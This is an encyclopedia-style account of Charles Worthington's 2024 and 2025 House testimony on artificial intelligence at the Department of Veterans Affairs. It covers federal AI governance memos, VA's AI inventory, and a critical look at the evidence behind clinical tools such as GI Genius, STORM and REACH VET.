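# Charles Worthington's testimony to Congress on artificial intelligence at the Department of Veterans Affairs

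## Worthington's job and the rules for AI at VA

Charles Worthington is a software developer who served as chief technology officer of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans. He later also became its chief artificial intelligence (AI) officer. He testified to House of Representatives subcommittees about VA's use of AI on 29 January 2024, 15 February 2024 and 15 September 2025. He announced his departure in March 2026.

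Worthington entered government in 2013 as a presidential innovation fellow, in a program that brings outside technologists into federal agencies for a limited period. He then helped create the U.S. Digital Service, a White House unit that recruited engineers and designers from technology companies. He moved to VA in May 2017, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Charles Worthington* (2025), the official biography for the last of the hearings. There he guided the work on the VA.gov website relaunched in 2018 and on VA's main mobile app in 2021. VA had no office of the chief technology officer when he arrived. By the time he left, his team had more than 100 engineers, designers, architects and product managers, according to his farewell post, which was covered in *VA’s top tech and AI official announces departure* by Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication on government technology. He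 led this team within the Office of Information and Technology (OIT), VA's central technology office, but the chief information officer (Kurt DelBene, at the time of the 2024 hearings) ran the office as a whole. In an interview for Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s head of AI sees his role as a ‘bridge’ to future use* (2024), Worthington said he expected AI components eventually to come built into standard software.

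Worthington was using his AI title publicly by 29 January 2024, when he introduced himself at a hearing as "the agency's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer". The chairman that day, Matthew Rosendale, used the title too. Both remarks are in the official transcript, the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *The Future of Data Privacy and Artificial Intelligence at VA* (2025). A trade report, GovCIO Media's *VA Taps CTO Charles Worthington With Dual AI Chief Role*, wrongly places the first public mention at the February 2024 hearing. The mistake is understandable, because the printed witness list for January gives only his older title, and his written statement for that day mentions only one chief AI officer, Gil Alterovitz. Alterovitz held that post within the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the part of VA that runs its hospitals and clinics, and also directed the National Artificial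 Intelligence Institute, VHA's AI research and development group. Worthington was chief AI officer for the whole department. Neither he nor Rosendale mentioned when VA had appointed him.

### The subcommittees and the department

Worthington testified before two subcommittees of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs. He appeared before the Subcommittee on Technology Modernization in January 2024 and September 2025, and before the Subcommittee on Health in February 2024. The technology subcommittee oversees VA's computer systems, including the replacement of its electronic health records and the protection of veterans' data. The January 2024 hearing was its third on privacy. The health subcommittee oversees the care that VHA provides, including its use of AI in clinics. Members can question officials and write legislation, but they do not approve individual AI tools.

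An agency witness speaks for the agency, and Rosendale invited Worthington to make his opening statement "on behalf of the VA". In January Worthington told members "I believe that AI represents a generational shift". His written statement for February, *Artificial Intelligence at VA* (2024), presents this as the agency's view by beginning the same sentence with "VA believes". When he had no answer, he could pass the question to an accompanying official or take it for the record, which is a promise to answer in writing after the hearing.

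In his January statement, Worthington said VHA had more than 9 million patients, over 120,000 clinicians and 1,200 medical facilities, and that VA held over 1,100 petabytes of sensitive data. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so this is roughly 120 gigabytes per patient, although the total also covers the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), which decides disability and other claims.

### The federal rules, 2020 to 2025

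Most of the rules that Worthington had to apply came from two presidents and the Office of Management and Budget. This White House budget office also tells agencies how to manage technology.

The oldest is the White House's *Executive Order 13960*, which Donald Trump signed on 3 December 2020. It sets nine principles for AI outside defense and intelligence, which in brief require AI to be lawful, purposeful, accurate, safe, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable. Its most practical requirement was the AI use case inventory, a yearly list of each agency's current and planned applications of AI, such as a tool that flags patients at risk of overdose. If a tool already in use conflicted with the principles, the agency had 120 days to draw up a plan to fix or retire it. Congress wrote the inventory into law in 2022, so it no longer depends on a president's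 order.

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. (A footnote in Worthington's January statement misdates it to 20 October.) Section 10.1, the part that shaped Worthington's job, gave the White House budget office 150 days to write guidance for agencies. The guidance was to require a chief AI officer and an AI governance board at each major agency, along with minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Both 2024 hearings fell within those 150 days, so Worthington was explaining how VA would meet requirements that the budget office had not yet finalized.

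The office's director, Shalanda Young, issued the guidance on 28 March 2024, the last day allowed. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, gave agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer and convene a board. It required the deputy secretary to chair the board and the chief AI officer to serve as vice-chair, whereas in January Worthington had said the two chaired it together. CBS News reported that the White House counted VA among the departments that already had a board.

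M-24-10 had two labels for AI that needed special care, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting". By 1 December 2024, a tool with either label had to meet nine minimum practices, including an impact assessment, testing in real-world conditions, evaluation by someone outside the development team, and plain-language notice to the people the tool was likely to affect. Rights-impacting AI also needed checks for discrimination. If a tool missed the deadline, the agency had to stop using it unless the budget office granted an extension or the agency's chief AI officer waived a requirement.

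By January 2025, VA accounted for most of the AI that federal agencies had labeled safety-impacting or rights-impacting, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). A VA spokesperson said much of VA's AI consisted of medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared. Differences in how agencies applied the labels may also partly explain VA's share. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 271 use cases, more than any other agency, but put only four of them under either label.

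Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through item (ggg) of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). That order did not revoke Trump's own 2020 order, which remains in effect. M-24-10 remained in effect until 3 April 2025, when the new budget director, Russell Vought, replaced it with M-25-21.

The tone of Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) is very different, with much about removing bureaucratic obstacles. The safeguards changed less. A single category, high-impact AI, took the place of the two labels. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, including their health and their access to government services. A tool can be high-impact even if a human checks its output. Agencies must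 presume that AI falls in the category when it is a principal basis for diagnosing patients, assessing their risks, treating them, or deciding requests for critical federal benefits. High-impact AI must meet seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment, with a plan for reducing risks;
- an AI impact assessment;
- monitoring of performance and harmful effects once the tool is in use;
- training for the people who operate it;
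- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- timely human review, and a chance to appeal where appropriate, for people affected by decisions made with AI;
- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put these practices in place, and they must safely stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The seven practices do not directly replace two of the 2024 duties, which were to notify the people affected and to test for differences in performance between demographic groups. The impact assessment must still cover any plans to prevent unlawful discrimination.

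M-25-21 also let other officials make some decisions that had been Worthington's. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could rule that a tool on the presumed list did not need the safeguards. Since April 2025, another official can make that ruling and notify the chief AI officer in writing, who may overturn it. Agencies must also let trained officials accept AI risks at the "lowest appropriate level". One VA AI leader told the department's inspector general that VA took this guidance as a directive to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", U.S. Medicine reported. In an internal message that the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) released under the freedom of information law, Worthington told colleagues that a new memo, apparently M-25-21, gave "clear direction". He said his office would help the owners of AI use cases meet its "streamlined requirements" and keep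 holding weekly office hours for them.

"High-impact" can mislead because the Department of Veterans Affairs' AI strategy, *Building the Future* (October 2025), seems to apply it to AI uses with large benefits, while the budget office uses it for a risk category.

### One tool's route to approval

A hypothetical AI tool might read the records of patients with diabetes and flag those likely to develop a foot ulcer, so that a nurse can call them in. It would go through five steps at VA. All five existed in some form when Worthington testified in early 2024. The 2025 memorandum changed the conditions attached to them but added no new steps.

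The team behind the tool first enters it in VA's AI use case inventory. The inventory also includes planned uses, so an entry doesn't mean the tool has been approved. According to Worthington's February statement, the 2023 inventory had over 100 use cases, 40 of them operational. The 2025 inventory, which VA released in January 2026, had 367. Use cases range from VA GPT, an internal assistant that generates text for staff, to an ambient scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. For the 2024 inventory, VA also had to mark which tools were safety- or rights-impacting. Since 2025, it has had to decide which tools are high-impact and track those decisions centrally.

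The next step is a review against the Trustworthy AI framework, six principles for judging AI uses that VA adopted in July 2023. Denis McDonough, then the secretary of veterans affairs, presented the framework as a foundation for earning veterans' trust, according to MeriTalk's *VA Launches New Trustworthy AI Framework*. The principles are VA's, but their applications to the foot-ulcer tool are only illustrations.

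- Purposeful: the tool meets a definite clinical need.
- Effective and safe: it finds the patients who need attention, and few of those it passes over come to harm.
- Secure and private: their records stay protected.
- Fair and equitable: it works as well for women as for men, although VA's patients are not representative of the country by gender, as Worthington acknowledged.
- Transparent and explainable: the nurse can see why it flagged someone.
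- Accountable and monitored: somebody answers for its results and keeps checking them.

Alterovitz told the January hearing that reviewers worked through a series of questions and judged each use case consistent or inconsistent with the principles. An inconsistent use case could get a plan to correct it. Worthington said that use cases had until then gone to VA's Data Governance Council, and that VA was still setting up the new AI governance board. Alterovitz added that four medical centers were also trying out their own AI oversight committees.

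Before the tool can handle live data, it needs an authority to operate, the security and privacy approval required for any VA computer system. Independent assessors examine the hardware and software, and an authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The vendor has no say in that decision. Worthington stressed in January that AI systems go through the same approval process as other systems. But the approval covers security and privacy, and a secure foot-ulcer tool could still flag the wrong patients. M-24-10 partly closed this gap by requiring agencies to include the independent evaluation of the AI itself in a release process such as this one. Under M-25-21, systems still need an authority to operate, but accepting the risks of the AI is a separate decision.

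VA tests a model before use to find out whether its predictions are good. In early 2024 Worthington described this testing in general terms, as comparing a model's outputs with the expected ones. From December 2024 the tests for safety- or rights-impacting tools had to mirror real conditions as closely as possible. In 2025 the foot-ulcer tool would presumably count as high-impact, because it assesses patients' risk. VA would then need a written assessment of the tool's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, with comments from a reviewer who did not help build the tool. The person who accepts the risk would also have to sign. The cost analysis and the signature were new in 2025. The nurse's involvement alone would not exempt the tool from these requirements, but VA could avoid them if its officials concluded in writing that the nurse's own examination, not the flag,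 was the principal basis for treatment.

The last requirement is monitoring, because a model that did well at launch may do worse later as patients and record-keeping change. The 2020 order already called for regular testing. M-24-10 required a human review with new tests at least once a year and after any significant modification. M-25-21 sets no fixed interval and requires testing and periodic human review "where feasible". If the foot-ulcer tool stopped performing well enough, VA would need a plan to take it out of use until staff fixed the problem. If they could not adequately reduce the risk, VA would have to abandon it.

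## The hearings of January and February 2024

Worthington said much the same thing at both hearings. He called AI a "generational shift", comparable to cloud computing or smartphones, and said VA would take a "measured approach" to it. He said that if VA used AI well, its staff could provide better health care, faster benefits decisions and more secure systems.

Worthington's examples were mostly medical. VA was running a contest, the AI Tech Sprint, for software that could write up medical visits or extract information from paper records, because paperwork was burning out its clinicians. The contest offered $1 million in prizes, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers urge VA to tread carefully with AI* (2024). VA was also using AI to predict cancer risk and to help doctors find growths in the colon. Worthington gave no example of AI speeding up a benefits decision in either of his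 written statements.

In his January statement, Worthington named data breaches, biased predictions in health care, and patient safety as the three main risks. He added that trustworthy AI could reduce them and bring VA "higher returns on investment". The February statement has no such list. Mariannette Miller-Meeks, the Iowa Republican and physician who chaired the February hearing, described a failure outside VA. A tool for detecting sepsis, an often fatal condition that develops quickly, had set off alerts for 18 percent of hospitalized patients but missed 67 percent of sepsis cases.

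### GI Genius and the missed polyps

The most specific benefit in the January statement concerns GI Genius, which highlights possible polyps for the doctor during a colonoscopy. Worthington wrote that it led to "a 50 percent reduction in missed colorectal polyps" and cited a 2022 trial. Wallace, Sharma and colleagues, in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Miss Rate of Colorectal Neoplasia*, gave 230 patients two colonoscopies on the same day, one with AI and one without, in random order. Adenomas (polyps that can become cancerous) that doctors found only on the second examination made up 15.5 percent of all adenomas when the AI examination came first, and 32.4 percent when the ordinary one did. For polyps of all kinds, the figures were 16.9 and 31.1 percent, according to Mayo Clinic's *AI-assisted colonoscopies reduce miss rate by 50 percent* (2022).

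"50 percent" is a fair rounding of the trial's result, but the trial was small and the difference was clearest for small and flat growths. The design can also exaggerate the benefit, because patients who began with an ordinary examination then had the more sensitive one, which was more likely to find whatever the first had missed. Cosmo Artificial Intelligence, the maker of GI Genius, paid for the trial (MDedge, 2022).

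VA was already running a much larger test of its own. It had installed the devices at randomly selected facilities starting in October 2022, and *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 of those facilities with 97 that were still waiting for the devices. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent with the devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent without them. This share is the better guide to what happened in VA's own clinics, though it was bound to move less than the miss rate because a patient with three adenomas counts once whether the doctor finds one or all three.

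Nobody has yet shown that the devices prevent cancers. *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy*, a review of seven trials, found that the device increased detection of adenomas overall but made no significant difference for advanced ones, which are the most worrying. By February 2024 VA had spent about $19 million on GI Genius and installed it in 106 facilities. VA later used its own results in deciding to buy the devices for all of them, Jason Dominitz said in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

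### January: control of AI and of veterans' data

The January hearing was about privacy. Rosendale began by asking who was in control and made the final decisions, since VA had an AI institute, a working group and various committees, many of which looked to him like "talking shops". Worthington pointed to the Data Governance Council and the planned AI governance board. Rosendale then asked whether anyone had ever rejected an AI use. Worthington began to answer, "I would have to go back," but Rosendale moved on before he could finish.

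The question was a good one because a review that has never rejected a proposal may not be rigorous, although VA could also have been fixing weak proposals during the review. Rosendale returned to the question in February but changed it partway through, asking instead whether any veterans had refused AI. Worthington knew of no examples. He did not answer the original question at either hearing.

When Keith Self, a Texas Republican, pressed for results, Alterovitz told him that the National Artificial Intelligence Institute was working on 15 to 20 projects, of which "maybe like three" were in widespread use. Worthington added that VA had other AI in operation, mainly in medical devices. In his next turn, Self noted that VA had given the subcommittee a list of 128 AI uses and the Senate a list of 300, and had described 21 as being in "advanced implementation". He asked why the numbers differed.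 Worthington called the inventory a "work in progress" that VA had compiled at different times for different White House memos, but he did not know about the particular lists. Alterovitz tried to explain, but Self told him, "I do not want a speculation".

The inventory was growing, but neither that nor the figures Worthington gave two and a half weeks later settle the matter. His figure of "over 100" uses is consistent with 128 but hard to reconcile with 300, and his figure of 40 operational uses is almost twice 21. VA may have been counting different things under similar names. MeriTalk later gave 40 as the number VA reported for 2023, apparently leaving out uses that were not yet operational.

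Self also asked what would happen to a company that released veterans' data. Worthington deferred to John Oswalt, a deputy chief information officer who handled privacy. Oswalt said he had seen agencies cancel contracts for nonperformance and thought an egregious case would probably go to the inspector general. Self was not satisfied and wanted severe penalties written into contracts from the start. FedScoop included his complaint in its headline, *House Republicans scrutinize VA for lack of AI disclosures, inadequate contractor sanctions*.

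Self cited "claims sharks", companies that make money from veterans' benefit claims. He said they had profited from personal information they got through Lighthouse, a VA program for sharing data with outside partners. Worthington said he was "not sure that we have called that a breach". He said VA had removed some partners from the program after its lawyers concluded that they were breaking the rules. Self thought this hardly deterred misuse, since a company could keep what it had gained and lose only its access.

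Worthington gave a fuller answer in his February statement, going well beyond cancellation. He said VA could end a contract, withhold payment, and use other remedies under procurement and health privacy law. It would refer serious misuse to the inspector general, the Justice Department and others for investigation and prosecution. He did not specify any amounts or give an example of VA imposing such a penalty. Self was not at the February hearing to respond.

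Rosendale asked whether VA was adding contract language to stop vendors from profiting from the data. Worthington said yes, but he described existing language, which limits vendors to specific uses. He also said that VA often keeps the data on its own systems, and that it would "want to look at" new language because AI had made the data more valuable.

Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick of Florida, the senior Democrat on the technology subcommittee, asked in January how VA would keep biased AI from affecting minority veterans' care. Worthington said reviewers had to understand the data behind a model and check its outputs, and that fairness was one of the framework's six principles. She then pointed out that VA had struggled to collect data on veterans' race, ethnicity and LGBT+ identity. This is a serious problem for his answer, because VA cannot easily check whether a model works worse for a group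 its records do not identify. Worthington said researchers had to keep the limits of VA's data in mind, and offered to answer part of the question later in writing.

Worthington had less to say about benefits. Cherfilus-McCormick's staff had visited a VBA site that used automated decision support, software that helps process claims, and had found employees divided on how useful it was. She asked how VA collected their feedback and how often the software worked as intended. Worthington was not familiar with the project and took both questions for the record, but he spoke in general terms about training employees and explaining to them what a system had done and why. She asked for a plan to collect feedback if VA did not already have one.

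Worthington said OIT had little room to add employees while Congress had not passed a long-term budget, so VA was moving existing staff around. He said it was "hard to start new things" while running all the old ones. His top priority was making it easier for AI experts to join the government, and he thought VA's mission could attract them.

Miller-Meeks, who joined the January hearing as a guest, asked whether VA trained AI on LAION, a large public dataset of images. She cited a report by the technology site Ars Technica that the dataset contained photographs from patients' medical records, which the patients had not agreed to release. Worthington did not know the dataset. Alterovitz promised to take the question back to the department and said VA had no standardized approach. Miller-Meeks also asked how VA kept its own records from leaking into public datasets. Worthington again pointed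 to contract terms and said VA would try to keep its data out of general-purpose models.

### Notice and consent at both hearings

In January Rosendale also asked Alterovitz and Stephania Griffin, VHA's privacy officer, whether VA told veterans when it fed their information into an AI model or when AI had produced an analysis that affected them. Griffin said that federal privacy law is "technology neutral", so VA has to tell patients how it collects, uses and shares their data, but not which technology it uses. "Correct, there is not a specific notice," she said. She thought VA's governance bodies should look at the matter more closely, and mentioned informed consent for medical procedures as a possible model.

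Later he gave two examples. One was research on using patients' genes to predict how surgery would turn out. He asked whether patients advised against an operation would know if the advice came from AI. The other was software that searched clinical notes for signs of suicide risk. Rosendale feared that veterans could lose their freedoms, including gun ownership, because of a false alarm, and that those who knew about the software might tell their doctors less. He asked how often the software was wrong.

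Alterovitz gave no error rate. He said that a person always reviewed the results, that research participants signed consent forms, and that VA was trying out "model cards", short explanations of a tool for patients or doctors. But he agreed that VA had no consistent disclosure process across its system. Nextgov's *VA should establish an AI disclosure process, Republican lawmaker says* (2024) connected the exchange with a bipartisan bill that would have made agencies disclose their use of automated systems in critical decisions, including those about health care.

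These concessions came from Griffin and Alterovitz. Rosendale followed up in February, when he attended the health subcommittee's hearing and asked Worthington when VA would put notice and informed consent in place. Worthington said OIT was working with VHA's ethics group and had no "specific time that we are aiming for". He expected disclosures to start from the AI use case inventory, which VA would first have to make understandable to patients.

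Rosendale objected that VA was using AI on veterans without giving them a choice, saying, "It is dangerous and it is dishonest." Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that he wanted VA to obtain consent before using AI in diagnosis and treatment. The inventory was a weak answer to this objection because it lists tools but not the patients on whom VA uses them. A veteran could read that VA had software for finding lung nodules and still not know whether it had examined their own scan, and reading the list would not give them a chance to refuse.

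Worthington raised a real difficulty with that demand. Much of VA's AI came as new features in medical products, such as ClearRead, which helps doctors read chest scans. VA's ethicists would have to work out which uses needed new rules and which the existing rules on standards of care and disclosure already covered. Doctors do not usually ask permission for each piece of software they use, and patients could end up not reading consent forms if every AI feature required one. But this is mainly an argument against separate consent, and much less one against telling patients that AI is being used. Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had made this distinction in January, when she said she would gladly let AI look at her results but would want to know about it.

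Rosendale also asked whether VA had evidence that AI could analyze any kind of test more accurately than a doctor's eye. Carolyn Clancy, a senior VHA official who accompanied Worthington in February, said VA did not. Her answer is consistent with the GI Genius claim, because the colonoscopy trial compared doctors using AI with doctors working without it, not AI alone with doctors.

### February: putting AI into clinics

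Julia Brownley of California, the health subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked how VA compared with private health care and teaching hospitals. "Right in the middle of the pack," Worthington said. His written statement has a section headed "VA Is a Federal Leader in Artificial Intelligence", but that section compares VA with other agencies. Clancy thought VA might be somewhat further ahead because of its size. Alterovitz said VA was well ahead in medical devices but less so where AI had to connect several systems, though like the other two he offered no measurement.

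Brownley then asked how VA would get from contests and pilots to tools that all its hospitals could use. Worthington said it needed suitable contracts, technical infrastructure, specialists to manage the tools, and training for the staff who would use them. He later singled out FedRAMP, the federal security approval for cloud services. He said many medical software companies do not know the process well because VA is a small customer in American health care.

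Charles Rockefeller, co-founder of the health software company CuraPatient, told the second panel that getting through FedRAMP had taken his company two years or more. He worried that smaller companies would give up. CuraPatient had won an earlier VA contest and hoped to expand its work there, so he had an interest in easier contracting. But he said he had nothing to gain on FedRAMP, since his company had already been through it.

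Gregory Murphy, a North Carolina Republican and urologist, doubted that clinicians could take on AI while they were still learning VA's new electronic health record, which Worthington said had reached "maybe four or five sites". Worthington agreed that AI had to fit into existing work and reduce the number of clicks. Murphy was enthusiastic about one use, the ambient scribe. Clancy said VA was testing such software and would try it in a simulation center in Orlando. Murphy also asked who would be liable if a doctor overrode an AI recommendation and the patient came to harm. Clancy stressed the importance of a human in the loop, which does not settle who would be liable.

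Miller-Meeks asked about suicide prevention. Worthington described REACH VET, a model that identifies the VA patients at highest risk so that clinicians can follow up, and another model that flags worrying remarks in customer feedback. According to his written statement, REACH VET had identified more than 117,000 veterans since 2017. VA's evaluation associated the program with fewer suicide attempts and mental health admissions. Clancy also mentioned a fall in deaths from all causes, but said it was hard to tell how much of the fall was related to suicide. VA could offer more evidence of benefit for REACH VET than for most of its AI, but the evaluation covers the whole program, including the follow-up care, not just the model.

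At the end of the first panel, Miller-Meeks asked whether VA would publish performance indicators for its AI strategy so that Congress and the public could follow its progress. Worthington called this an "excellent suggestion". He said VA would update the strategy in the coming year and that indicators "would be a great idea", but he did not promise to publish them.

### Questions taken for the record

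At the January hearing, VA's witnesses deferred ten questions, seven of them Worthington's. Some were not about AI. Rosendale asked about two data breaches. In Asheville, North Carolina, VA had sent files on about 1,500 veterans to three people. In Clarksburg, West Virginia, it had mailed letters to 700 veterans with their Social Security numbers in the address line. Cherfilus-McCormick asked about a proposal to close computer accounts after 30 days without use instead of 90, which worried the medical schools that send students to VA.

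| Question | Asked by | Left with |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone at VA ever rejected an AI use? | Rosendale | Worthington |
| What are the details of VA's safeguards against data breaches? | Cherfilus-McCormick | Griffin |
| How does VA make up for gaps in its demographic data? | Cherfilus-McCormick | Worthington |
| Does VA train AI on the LAION dataset? | Miller-Meeks | Worthington, Alterovitz |
| Does VA collect feedback from staff on the claims software? | Cherfilus-McCormick | Worthington |
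| How often does that software's output meet expectations? | Cherfilus-McCormick | Worthington |
| How long did the response to the Asheville breach take? | Rosendale | Oswalt |
| How long did the response to the Clarksburg breach take? | Rosendale | Oswalt |
| Why are inactive accounts a privacy risk? | Cherfilus-McCormick | Worthington |
| How will VA keep students from waiting for new accounts? | Cherfilus-McCormick | Worthington |

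Not all of these were firm promises. Worthington never finished his sentence about rejected uses, though Rosendale said in February that he "took the question back". Worthington offered to answer on the privacy risk of inactive accounts only if Cherfilus-McCormick had specific questions. Nobody formally took a question for the record in February, but Clancy offered to keep Rosendale informed about the ethics work on notice.

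The government printed both hearing records in 2025, and neither table of contents lists any written answers from VA. Apart from the witnesses' statements, the January record from the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs lists only the Ars Technica article, and the February one lists four statements from outside contributors. VA may have sent the members replies that the committee did not print.

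## The hearing of September 2025

Worthington sounded less cautious when he testified for the third time, on 15 September 2025. In 2024 he had promised a "measured approach" to AI, but now he said VA would "aggressively deploy this new technology while remaining committed to strong controls". The official transcript, the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also includes his milder written statement, which says only that VA is "working rapidly". The change fits memorandum M-25-21, in which the White House budget office had told agencies in April to speed up their use of AI. FedScoop noticed the change and headlined its report on the hearing *VA leader eyes ‘aggressive deployment’ of AI as watchdog warns of challenges*.

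The subcommittee's new chairman was Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, and its new senior Democrat was Nikki Budzinski of Illinois. Barrett was hopeful about AI but wanted evidence that it was safe. Budzinski said the hearing felt "like a distraction" while VA was struggling with its basic computer systems. Evan Carey, acting director of the National Artificial Intelligence Institute, accompanied Worthington and answered some of the questions.

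Worthington listed five priorities: giving AI tools to more of the staff, redesigning important work processes around AI, funding the most promising projects first, preparing employees to use AI, and governing it openly and effectively. He also acknowledged four difficulties: making new tools work with VA's complicated existing systems, meeting strict security rules, recruiting and keeping AI experts, and covering the added cost of extending commercial tools to more people. In his written statement, he asked Congress to fund VA fully instead of passing another stopgap budget.

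### Counting the uses

Worthington said VA's 2024 inventory had 227 AI use cases, nearly 100 more than the year before, and that 82 percent of them came from VHA. Harris, the witness for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave different figures. *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (Harris, 2025) states that VA reported 40 uses in 2023 and 229 in 2024.

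The difference between 227 and 229 is trivial, and nobody explained it, but the difference for 2023 matters more. Worthington's "nearly 100 more" implies about 130 uses that year, close to the list of 128 that Keith Self had cited in January 2024. Harris's 40 is the number that Worthington had described as operational in February 2024. But the 2024 total includes tools still in development, one of which Harris used as an example, so comparing it with 40 operational tools exaggerates the growth. Counted the same way in both years, the inventory probably less than doubled, whereas by Harris's figures it grew almost sixfold.

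Harris told members that 64 percent of the 229 uses, or about 147, were high-impact. The share was 72 percent for VHA alone. The high-impact category did not yet exist when VA compiled the 2024 inventory, so Harris was presumably counting uses with either of the two older labels. Worthington gave no comparable figure.

GAO had also found in December 2023 that some required information in the inventory was missing or wrong, and Harris wrote that VA had still not carried out GAO's recommendation to correct this. Worthington said the inventory made VA one of the country's most transparent health systems. Publishing the inventory does make VA more transparent, but members could not rely on every entry.

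### VA GPT and the staff survey

According to Worthington's written statement, over 85,000 people were using VA GPT for tasks such as drafting emails and summarizing documents. Users who answered a survey thought it saved them 2.5 hours a week on average, and more than 80 percent said it made them more efficient. He added at the hearing that 73 percent could spend more time using their professional skills and 68 percent were more satisfied with their jobs.

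The survey is too weak to show that all 85,000 users saved that much time, which would give VA over 200,000 more hours a week, equal to the work of about 5,300 full-time employees. Worthington did not say how many users had answered the survey, and people who like a tool may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Users also had to guess how long their work would have taken without help. The same problem affects his figure for GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for writing software, which he said was saving more than 2,000 developers over eight hours a week each.

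Worthington's speech and written statement differ on who could use generative AI. He told the subcommittee that "all VA employees now have access" to a secure tool, and later said the same of VA GPT. But his written statement lists access for 100 percent of staff as a goal for the next 12 months. VA may have opened the tool to everyone after he submitted the statement, or he may have described the goal as though VA had already met it. No member asked him about the discrepancy.

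### The evidence for the clinical claims

Worthington's written statement described STORM, the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation, which estimates how likely patients with opioid prescriptions are to have an overdose or a suicide-related event in the next year. He wrote that care teams had reviewed over 28,700 veterans identified by STORM in the past year, "decreasing mortality in high-risk patients by 22 percent". The mortality figure appears only in the written statement.

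The 22 percent figure matches the result of a randomized trial at VA's 140 medical centers that ended in March 2020, so it cannot describe the past year's reviews. At first, every center had to review patients in the top 1 percent of predicted risk. VA then extended the requirement to the top 5 percent, at different times for two randomly chosen groups of centers. Researchers followed 44,042 patients whose risk fell between the two thresholds, each for up to 127 days. After statistical adjustment, the odds of death were 22 percent lower when a review was mandatory.

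This is better evidence than VA has for most of its AI, but it supports the mandatory reviews rather than the model itself. Doctors could already use STORM before the requirement widened, so the trial did not compare care with and without the model. It also excluded the patients at the highest risk. The researchers added deaths as an outcome after the trial began. They found no significant difference in the original outcomes, such as overdoses, falls and suicide-related events, although closer attention to patients may have led doctors to record more of these events.

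In a second, more worrying analysis of the same trial, the wider review requirement raised the odds of death within 90 days by 74 percent among patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. The increase was much larger among those who had received opioid prescriptions before the diagnosis but none afterward. Deaths from stopping prescriptions are a plausible danger of a program that makes doctors look harder at opioid use, though this result does not prove that stopping them killed these patients. Worthington's statement names people with opioid use disorder among those STORM is meant to protect, and it should have mentioned this result.

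Worthington was more careful in his claim about REACH VET, the suicide-risk program, writing that it had identified nearly 135,500 veterans since 2017 and reduced suicide attempts. Each month its model flags the 0.1 percent of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) was a nonrandomized study of 173,313 patients. People flagged during a crisis often improve anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the program's effect. The study therefore compared the flagged patients' progress with that of patients just below the cutoff and of similar groups from before the program existed. It found fewer documented suicide attempts, psychiatric admissions and emergency visits among the flagged patients, but no difference in deaths.

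Two months before the hearing, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the follow-up to two years and again found no association between the program and deaths from suicide or any other cause. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Dent and colleagues calculated that detecting a 10 percent difference in suicide risk over a year would require about 1.4 million patients. Worthington did not claim that REACH VET reduced deaths, but members who heard only about suicide attempts could easily have assumed that it did.

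Budzinski asked Carey to commit that VA would never use AI, including chatbots, in place of frontline staff in a mental health crisis. Carey said he knew of no current plans to use AI as a treatment in place of providers, but he did not make the commitment. He also said that when REACH VET flagged someone, a person reviewed the information and decided whether to get in touch.

Worthington's last major clinical figure was wrong. He said that AI-assisted colonoscopy had increased adenoma detection rates by 21 percent. In a talk summarized by ASGE (2025), a professional society for endoscopists, VA's Jason Dominitz reported a 21 percent increase in the *odds* of detection. The odds are the number of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma divided by the number in which they did not, and they rise much faster than the rate when the rate is near 50 percent. In the results that Dominitz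 and colleagues published, the rate rose by about 4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 8 percent, whereas a 21 percent increase would have been more than 10 points.

Worthington also overstated the benefit to patients. His written statement says, reasonably, that higher detection "is associated with" fewer late-stage cancers and deaths, but in his spoken testimony he said the devices were "reducing" both, which nobody has shown. According to Dominitz and colleagues, it is also unknown whether doctors who rely on the devices lose some of their own skill.

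### Vendors, recordings and telling veterans

Barrett asked how VA made sure that companies obeyed contracts forbidding them to reuse veterans' data. Worthington said there was no "second set of rules" for AI. VA reviewed each system before putting veterans' data into it, and vendors had to attest that they met its requirements. When a vendor helped train a model, the contract limited its use of health data to that purpose, and the work often took place on systems that VA controlled. Large language models ran in secured areas that cloud companies had set aside for VA.

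These are useful protections, especially keeping the data on VA's own systems. But Barrett had asked about enforcement, and Worthington mostly described checks and promises made before a system went live. He described no later audit that would catch a vendor breaking its contract. Barrett also wondered whether VA should consider the value of its data when it paid AI companies. He did not want a company to "leach that information out solely for their benefit". Worthington replied, "We agree," but mentioned no policy on it.

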